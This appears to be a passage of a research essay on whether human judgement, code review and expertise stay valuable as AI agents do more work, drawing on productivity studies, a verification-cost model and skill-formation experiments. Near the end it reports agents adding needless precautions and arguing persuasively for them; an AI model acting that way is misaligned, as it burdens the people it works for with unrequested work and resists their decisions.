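Agents with a fair amount of ability can still get a result of "none useful". If researchers reject all 20 designs they review, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. A person who could recognise the useful designs might find 14 in a batch of 100. That would make evaluative judgement more valuable, at least until the agents began to repeat themselves, as the large groups in *IdeaTaste* may have done.

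Progress can also stay hidden below a threshold. Suppose an evaluation design is useful only if it gets five separate things right, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50%, only 3% of its designs are useful. At 70% the share is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. The chance rises by 20 points each time, but someone who looks only for useful designs sees little progress at first and then a sudden jump. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about research ideas and argues for measuring partial progress so that the jump is less surprising.

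METR's comparison of evaluation designs across a year offers some evidence, but only in the form of two verbal grades. The critique ratings and GDPval are numerical, and both show rapid gains between 2024 and 2025, when the best models were still behind people or roughly level with them. Margondai and colleagues find that where AI has overtaken experts, it has often gone from well below them to level or better in one to two years. Their best-documented cases are examinations and competitions with definite answers, so the same timetable may not apply to judgement.

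There is not yet a data series for judgement like the one for time horizons, which covers dozens of models on a common scale over several years. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Better models will make this harder, because only a good judge can tell apart two pieces of work that are both nearly as good as an expert's.

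## Can people check the work that agents produce?

Deciding whether a piece of work is acceptable usually takes less skill than judging how it compares with an expert's. For example, before a firm uses a new invoice export, it needs to check that the totals match its records and that its accountant's software can open the file. But agents can produce such work much faster than people can check it, which is why many writers expect checking to become the bottleneck.

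Suppose that a change to a program takes one person 6 hours to write and a colleague 1 hour to review. If an agent writes the code and a person spends half an hour directing it, the change needs 1.5 hours of human time instead of 7, a speed-up of about 4.7 times. If review takes 1.5 hours because nobody on the team knows the new code, the speed-up falls to 3.5. A faster agent wouldn't change either figure, because both count only human time. Margondai and colleagues make a similar point about the claim that models finish professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. They note that this figure includes only the time and money spent running the model, and leaves out specifying the task and checking the result.

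The example also assumes that anyone who could write the code can review it. Suppose a team of seven, each working seven hours a day, finishes seven changes a day without agents, and one person does all the reviewing. With agents, at 2 hours of human time per change, the team could finish 24 a day if everyone reviewed. But if the same person still does all the reviewing, at 1.5 hours per change, the team finishes fewer than five, which is less than before. It then has to find more reviewers, review less thoroughly or automate the review.

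### A model of the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In the simple version of the model, having an agent do task i costs

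c_A(i) = i / K,

where K is computing power multiplied by the stock of knowledge that AI can draw on. As K grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. Having a person check the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S,

where w is the checker's wage, t(i) is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, but a bad investment in a new company may take years to fail. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. Computing power doesn't appear in this formula, so the cost of checking stays where it is while the cost of execution falls.

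A firm uses an agent when the agent's cost, c_A, is below the wage, and it can afford to check the result when the cost of checking, c_H, is below its checking budget, B. These two conditions divide all work into four groups.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are cheaper than people | Agents do it and people check it | Agents do it unchecked |
| People are cheaper than agents | People do it, and others can check it | People do it, and nobody can readily check it |

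Suppose agents are cheaper at 40% of tasks, people can afford to check 50%, and 30% of tasks meet both conditions. Agents then do 10% of all tasks unchecked. If K doubles, agents become cheaper at 80% of tasks. Even if the overlap grows to 45%, agents now do 35% of all tasks unchecked, although people can still afford to check 50%. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the first share minus the second, which rises here from −10 to +30 percentage points. They acknowledge that some work can go unchecked even when the gap is negative, so the unchecked share is the better measure of risk.

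Firms bear only part of the harm when such work fails, so they use agents for it. Stricter liability or compulsory insurance would raise B, which would increase demand for people who can check the work. The model therefore predicts that expert checkers will find work mainly where failure is expensive for the firm, as in medicine, finance and defence. Better experts don't always make checking cheaper. If one expert works twice as fast as another but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

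Catalini and colleagues expect three kinds of human work to become scarce: checking results and taking responsibility for them, settling conflicts between aims, and acting where nobody has useful data yet. They expect checking to outlast the kind of judgement that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb study, because they think agents will learn to spot opportunities and choose actions. Their other reason is that someone who can recognise good work from one agent still can't review the work of a hundred agents at once.

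However, the model assumes part of this conclusion. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once a test can perform it, so verification is by their definition whatever machines cannot yet measure. That work is bound to need people, but the model can't be used to predict how much of it will remain. The model also counts the whole wait before the truth comes out as a cost of verification, on the grounds that the checker is responsible in the meantime. That seems to overstate the cost for an investor who can make other investments while she waits. Catalini and colleagues also give no estimates of how fast either cost is changing.

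### When checking trains the replacement

Catalini and colleagues also describe a threat to the checkers, which they call the codifier's curse. When a tax accountant corrects an agent's treatment of an unusual pension, her employer gains an example that it can use to train the next agent. In the model, the knowledge available to AI grows by

β × T

through this channel, where T is the time experts spend checking and β is how efficiently the firm's systems record what they do. This raises K, and so lowers the cost of automating the accountant's own work.

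An accountant could refuse to share what she knows, but this helps her little if other accountants will sell the same knowledge. Each expert does better by taking the wage now, though they might all earn more over their careers if they all refused. High pay for checking may therefore reduce how long it stays well paid.

The curse should affect experts more when the same problems keep coming back, because an agent then learns more from their corrections. If tax law changes every year, many of last year's corrections are out of date, so the accountant still has something to add. A record of corrections also links rejected choices to better ones, and this kind of evidence has helped models catch up in other areas of judgement.

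### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence that something other than writing code now limits software production. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compares how their output changed over the next 30 weeks. The table adds up the effects of autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and agents that work alone.

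| Weekly output per developer | With all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They fitted it to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If output at one stage grows by a factor G, output at the next grows by

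(0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, gives 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10.2%. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the formula gives only 9.5%, so under this model, better autocomplete would have added almost no further releases.

Agents did better than the formula predicts because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The calculation also holds human effort at each stage fixed, but developers can use the time they save for reviewing.

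Demirer and colleagues did not measure review time, so checking is only one possible cause of the slowdown. A team that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule and put twice as many features in each version. There may also be too few customers, and faster checking won't help if people have no time for more apps. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

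### Twice the output with less review

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied review directly by following 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged into the product. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers compared developers who took up AI with colleagues in the same months and estimated that AI use raised output by about 46%. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected the whole company.

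Because the number of active developers also grew, the company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

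The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers did not follow it with bug fixes more often than with new features. The extra output also seems to have been substantive, since the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features grew faster than total output.

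These results partly support the bottleneck claim. Reviewers had more work than they could handle, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merging. But the company still doubled its output by letting more changes through with little or no human review. Review doesn't limit a firm's output if the firm can skip it, though skipping it may cause problems later.

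It is hard to tell from undone changes whether it did. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults, or human review may never have caught many. In either case, human review was worth less than the bottleneck claim implies. But the faults may still be there. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands becomes a problem only when somebody has to change it. He and his colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. They also chose a favourable case, a company with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. In the company's older code, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

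The two studies' results are closer than their headlines make them appear. For pull requests, Demirer and colleagues found 2.5 times the output, and He and colleagues found 2.1 times. But He and colleagues did not count releases, so the company they studied may have hit the same limits after the pull-request stage.

Review has become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run large AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes, so code by people is getting less attention as well. The drop may partly reflect longer code, since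 the same number of comments on twice as many lines halves the rate.

### How well people check

When a reviewer approves work without commenting, others can't tell whether the reviewer read it carefully or only glanced at it. There is reason to worry about glances, because people tend to accept what a machine suggests without enough scrutiny. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Margondai and colleagues consider it the main way teams of people and AI fail.

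In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, who classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong.

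Better AI can make people check less carefully. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 recruiters assess job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI.

Checking a task can become less valuable as agents improve, unless each failure does more harm. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10% of its tasks and a reviewer catches 80% of them. For every 100 tasks, she prevents 8 failures and misses 2. A better agent makes mistakes in only 2% of tasks, but she is less attentive and catches 40% of them, so she prevents 0.8 failures and misses 1.2. Customers are better off because fewer failures get through, but she would have to review ten times as many tasks to prevent as many failures as before.

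Governments often require human checking anyway. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the required checking, and that the requirement can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He proposes that agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it. His survey suggests that the law can create paid work for human checkers whether or not they catch many mistakes, so growth in such jobs would be weak evidence that checking is a valuable skill.

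### When machines do the checking

Software tests already do much of the checking without a person, but they try a program only on particular cases. A machine-checked proof can cover every case, and a small, trusted program confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody has to understand the proof to rely on it. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification and point out that firms can safely use an agent whose workings they don't understand if they can cheaply confirm its result.

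But a proof establishes only its formal statement. An agent could prove that the total in the invoice export always equals the sum of its rows, and the export could still include cancelled invoices that the accountant wanted left out. Somebody has to make sure that the statement matches what the firm wants, which raises the same difficulties as specifying the task.

AI reviewers can look for faults that nobody wrote a test for, but they also create some work. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review of it, between 13% and 23% let AI produce review comments on its own, and 89% checked whether comments that AI had posted were valid. Interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because they already have too much to review, but the survey does not show that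 it solves this problem.

An AI reviewer may also overlook the same faults as the agent it reviews if both have learnt from similar data, and the review then gives false confidence. Catalini and colleagues assume that this effect is large, but they don't estimate it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges gave about as much information as two independent votes.

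Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of faults. If nine reviewers made mistakes independently, all nine would miss the same fault about once in two million times. If their mistakes overlap so much that they are worth only two independent reviewers, they miss about 4% of faults, and adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. Tests that run the code would help more, because they can fail even when every AI reviewer has approved the code. Human reviewers share blind spots too, and AI review that misses 4% of faults may be much better than a tired colleague who approves without reading.

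Cheaper checking could also lead firms to do far more of it. Hill compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. A company whose staff used to check 1,000 of its 10,000 transactions might have AI check them all. If the AI passes 2% of them on to staff, they now check 200. Staff would check more transactions than before only if the AI passed on more than 10%, though the cases that reach them will probably be harder. Hill presents the paradox as a hypothesis, and it could hold for checking by machines without holding for checking by people.

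Hill separates evaluation, which compares something with a standard, from deciding which considerations matter and from authorising the organisation to act on them. For the film app, AI could confirm that favourites are kept when a user signs out and that the new code doesn't affect billing. Somebody still has to decide whether it matters that favourites reveal a user's political interests, which takes goal-setting judgement, and then whether to release the feature. The release decision may take only a minute, and a firm can settle many such decisions in advance with a rule. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to approve some changes automatically by the end of the study.

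The work that remains for people could therefore be important without employing many of them. Skilled checkers also don't receive all of the reward for taking responsibility. Catalini and colleagues expect customers to pay for guaranteed results, which only a firm with enough money to cover the losses can offer. A skilled checker makes the guarantee cheaper to provide, but part of the price goes to whoever puts up the money.

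## Does a person, and an experienced one above all, improve what agents produce?

A reviewer can also make work worse by rejecting a good result or changing a right answer to a wrong one. So even if firms employ people to check what AI produces, we still need to know whether the checking improves it.

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, run before agents became common, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than people alone when they outperformed AI, but worse than AI alone when AI outperformed them.

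For example, suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair gets 80 questions right, ten fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to pick the right answer in at least 28 of the 34 disagreements. If she is the one who gets 90 right and the AI gets 70, picking is just as hard, but she can keep her own answer whenever she is unsure and do no worse on those questions than she would alone.

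She would choose better if AI systems reported their own confidence reliably. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models mostly put their confidence at 80–100%, whether or not they were right. They also warn against applying the meta-analysis to current models, because most of the experiments used older and often very simple systems. The results also varied widely, and chance explains only about 2% of that variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of work.

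Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let a randomly chosen half consult GPT-4, a model from 2023. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

In these experiments the person and the AI worked on the same question, whereas people who direct agents often supply information that the agent lacks. In *SWE-Clar*, for example, agents did far better once they could question a simulated client. To help this much, the client only needs to know what the software should do.

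Sometimes a person contributes very little. Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, describes asking Claude Fable for an interactive map of how far a traveller can get from a chosen city in a given time. The agent looked up more than 2,200 flights, train timetables and road speeds, and made hundreds of small choices that Mollick never saw. He noticed that remote places such as Greenland had only estimated travel times and told the agent to find the real ones. This improved the map, but anyone who had looked at Greenland on it could have made the same request.

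### Assistants helped novices most

The first large studies of who gains from generative AI tested assistants, whose suggestions a person can use or ignore. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, a guide to this research, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer support workers and found that novices' productivity rose by about 30%. The guide also covers an experiment with management consultants, in which the weaker performers improved by 43% and the stronger ones by 17%. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers on professional tasks.

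Programmers showed the same pattern. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reports three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. A likely reason is that these assistants supplied what experienced workers already knew, such as how to calm an angry customer or write a common function.

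MIT Sloan notes that the less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the assistant. This can distort comparisons between junior and senior developers. If a tool makes every user 30% more productive, but 80% of juniors and 50% of seniors use it, average output rises by 24% among juniors and 15% among seniors. Adoption of agents differs by seniority too. In an Anthropic survey of researchers, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents at least weekly, and the rate among tenured professors was less than half that. The professors who use agents are probably keener on them than most of their colleagues, so their results may not show how much experience is worth in general.

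### Experienced developers in their own code

METR's first trial seemed to show that experienced people gain the least from AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial of 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

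Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. People can be badly wrong about whether they work well with AI, which is a reason to be cautious about engineers' accounts of what they add to an AI's work.

The trial had no novices, so it can't show that experience caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, among them the developers' familiarity with their projects and how much context was unwritten. Both fit the earlier comparison on METR's own software, where maintainers were much faster than contractors. If a maintainer needs two hours for a task and a newcomer needs ten, an AI tool that doubles the newcomer's speed saves five hours. The same tool may save the maintainer nothing, because reading and correcting its work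 can take her as long as doing the task herself.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with better tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
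| The 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| The 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates for the second experiment probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

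Leaving out even one such task can greatly change the result. A developer might have nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10% and one 20-hour task that it cuts to 2 hours. AI saves her 52% of her time across all ten tasks, but if she withholds the long one, the experiment measures a saving of 10%. It had also become difficult to measure how long tasks took, since some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR (2026) concluded that AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much.

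The returning developers' result still matters for the argument about experience because they knew their projects well. The estimate for them moved from a loss of time to a saving within about a year. The new recruits, who often worked on smaller and younger projects, appear to have saved less. The difference could easily be chance because the intervals are so wide, but it does not support the idea that AI helps people less when they know their code better.

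METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of refusals because every participant uses AI. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

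This speed-up measures how much a better model helps a person. Measuring what the person adds would require comparing Fable 5 under human direction with Fable 5 working alone on the same script. If Fable 5 would have done just as well alone, the 4.4 hours of human work added nothing, however large the gain over Opus 4.6.

### What experienced people do with agents

In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, Sarkar (2025), an economist at the University of Chicago, studied users of Cursor. Merged code changes rose by 39% at 24 organisations that used the agent, relative to eight comparison organisations. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an extra 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's output. If one developer accepts 50 of an agent's 100 changes, a colleague with 6.6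 more years of experience would accept about 53.

Developers with 6.6 more years of experience were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code. People who planned first accepted more of the agent's work, perhaps because their instructions were clearer. But they may also have given the agent tasks that suited it better or reviewed its work less strictly, so their higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that the software was better.

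Anthropic's analysis of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions measures success more directly. An AI model rated each user's expertise at the task and judged whether the user achieved their goal. A "verified" success also needed firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of occupation.

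| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after the session ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Expertise mattered most in sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. Novices reached verified success in 4% of these sessions and experts in 15%. Experts also delegated more at a time, and each of their prompts led to about 12 agent actions, compared with 5 for each novice prompt.

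However, some of this may be circular. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. When a session goes badly for reasons outside the user's control, she may be rated less expert than she is. The controls for task and occupation don't remove this problem, because the rating and the outcome come from the same transcript.

If the pattern is real, people working with agents gain more from becoming competent at a task than from going on to master it. Moving from novice to intermediate raises verified success by at least 13 percentage points, while moving from intermediate to expert adds at most 5. Far more people can become competent at a task than can master it, which limits how scarce the skill is.

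Practice with the tool itself changes how people supervise. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let routine steps go unchecked and intervene when something looks wrong.

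### Did the advantage move from novices to experts?

*Who the Agent Rewards* points out that the early and later studies did not measure the same thing, so the apparent shift from assistants that helped novices to agents that favour experts may not be so simple.

| Study | What the AI did | What the researchers compared | Result by experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Suggested replies | Work with AI and without it | Novices gained most |
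| Cui and colleagues | Suggested code | Work with AI and without it | Less experienced developers gained most |
| Becker and colleagues (2025) | Answered questions and edited code | Work with AI and without it | Experienced developers lost time (no novices took part) |
| Sarkar | Carried out coding tasks | Agent users with one another | Experienced users accepted more |
| Anthropic | Carried out coding and other tasks | Agent users with one another | People who knew the task succeeded more often |

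A novice can gain more from an agent than an expert does and still succeed less often with it. For example, a novice might complete 5% of a set of tasks alone and 15% with an agent, while an expert completes 25% alone and 33% with the agent. The novice gains 10 percentage points and the expert 8, but the expert still succeeds more than twice as often with the agent. Sarkar's acceptance rates and Anthropic's success rates can't rule out that novices gain more, because they don't show what the same people would have done without the agent.

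The size of a gain also depends on which tasks are measured. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on "old tasks", which people did before they had AI, from the speed-up on "new tasks", which they choose once they have it. Suppose a developer used to spend four hours a day fixing faults and four writing small internal tools. AI makes the tools five times as fast to write but doesn't help with the faults. Her old day's work now takes 4.8 hours, a speed-up of about 1.7. Because tools now take less time, she switches to two hours of faults and six of tools. That work would have taken 32 hours without AI, so the speed-up on new tasks is 4. The gain in value is somewhere between 1.7 and 4, because many of the extra tools weren't worth writing before.

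This affects comparisons between novices and experts, because novices may change what they do more. An accountant who could not program may now use an agent to write a script that reconciles her accounts, though the agent may save her little time on her old tasks. A trial like METR's, in which developers choose tasks they could do with or without AI, would leave out most of what she gained.

A real shift towards experts is still plausible. An assistant helps with one step at a time while the person decides the steps, but an agent needs somebody to describe the whole task and notice when it has gone wrong. Experienced people tend to be better at both. In the mammography experiment, for instance, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. Researchers could test for a shift directly by giving novices and experts the same tasks, assigning some of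 each group to work with an agent and others without one, and also running the agent alone. None of the studies in the table did all of this.

### Knowing the craft and knowing the code

The evidence that general experience of a craft improves results is weaker than the evidence for knowledge of one codebase, firm or client. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. Managers did slightly better than the software group. The five-point gap is small for a skill that takes years to learn, though non-programmers may have attempted easier programs.

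Anthropic measures expertise by task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can tell the agent which rules a script must enforce and spot the month-end case it gets wrong.

In *You have to beat the models at something*, Goedecke (2026) makes a similar argument about software engineers, based on his own work. At the start of 2026 he thought models could not reliably make working changes to large codebases, and by August he thought they could. He therefore doubts that engineers can stay ahead for long by moving into technically harder work. The mistakes he still sees happen mostly because agents lack information about a particular system. For example, an agent might rewrite something that already exists elsewhere in the code, or make a change somewhere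 other than where the company normally puts such things.

He also describes errors of "paranoia", in which an agent guards against problems that will never occur. In the film app, an agent might build a complicated system to keep the number of favourites exactly up to date on every phone. Someone who knows the app can point out that nobody minds if the number is a minute old, and delete thousands of lines of code. A skilled outside engineer might suspect the system was excessive, but would not know whether another part of the app relied on the exact number.

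Goedecke thinks that having a second agent review the first makes this worse, because developers train models to find small faults whether or not they matter. Agents can also produce persuasive arguments for their precautions, so a person needs both the knowledge and the confidence to overrule them.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives some support to the claim about ignorance. Agents wrote fixes for real bugs in open-source projects, and according to METR, the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected fixes may have had flaws that any good programmer would notice, so local knowledge may explain only part of the result. Agents might also have been able to correct them after seeing a maintainer's comments.

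Agents can acquire some kinds of local knowledge more easily than others. An agent that searches more thoroughly will find the existing module, and a team can write its conventions into its standing rules for agents. But there may be no record of whether users mind an old number. Goedecke himself expects the advantage to last only until models can learn continuously from their work or take in far more context at once.

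Local knowledge is clearly scarce, since perhaps three people understand a firm's billing system, but it is valuable mainly to that firm. An engineer who has worked with the system for five years may save her employer weeks of work, while another company would pay only for her general skill. Her employer may therefore have to pay her only a little more than the other company would, unless she can credibly threaten to leave.

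## How do people gain judgement if agents do the practice work?

Engineers usually get to know a firm's billing system well by fixing its faults and adding small features. Agents now do much of that work. If fewer people get the practice, fewer will gain the judgement, which could become scarce even if demand for it never grows. The argument's fourth premise, that few people can do the remaining tasks and others can't quickly learn to, may therefore become true because of agents.

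Without practice, beginners might never acquire judgement, and experienced people might lose it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes the skills people already have from those the next generation is developing, and points out that data on AI use are far more informative about existing skills. A firm whose senior staff direct agents well can look healthy for years while its juniors learn little. The paper does not claim that current evidence shows AI eroding learning on a large scale.

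### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they think the human operator is unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

An operator who monitors a computer and takes over from it when needed is badly placed to do either. Her skill fades when she doesn't use it, yet she needs more skill than normal when she takes over, because something has usually gone wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but somebody responding to an alarm has no time for that. People also lose attention after about half an hour of watching for a rare event. And if the firm installed the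 computer because it makes better decisions than she does, she has no good way of knowing which of its decisions to reject.

Bainbridge also noted that former manual operators were supervising the first automated plants, and that there was concern that later generations would lack the skills those plants relied on. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because people understand and remember little of what they never use. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. A supervisor who has to step in on 10% of an agent's 500 tasks a year gets 50 chances to practise. If the rate falls to 1%, the supervisor gets only five, and those are probably harder.

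If Bainbridge's argument applies to AI agents, we would expect today's experienced engineers to supervise them well for a while, their successors to do it less well, and the gap to widen as agents improve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it does apply, and that supervising agents erodes the skills supervision requires. But an engineer, unlike the operator of a failing plant, can often undo a faulty change and spend an afternoon studying it. Bainbridge's points about lost knowledge therefore apply better to software than her points about speed.

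### Learning with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. Fifty-two programmers worked on two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though it is about 15% of the marks. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the group with AI about 70% of the time. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill that supervisors of agents need. People without AI had also met more errors during the tasks, typically three instead of one, and had to solve them on their own. AI did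 not save a significant amount of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
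| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%. All 24 together averaged 51%, which implies that the group without AI averaged about 66%. So people who used AI to understand the work seem to have learnt about as much as people without it. However, participants chose how to use AI, so those who used it to understand the work may have been more curious or more capable programmers who would have scored well anyway.

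The experiment lasted about an hour, and over half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. It therefore shows how programmers learn a new tool, but is weaker evidence of how a beginner becomes an engineer. It also didn't test whether participants could decide what to build.

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

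The agent users built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, because the agent users started from better code but understood it less. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

When they used the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less. An employer who judges juniors by their output could therefore fail to notice which of them are learning.

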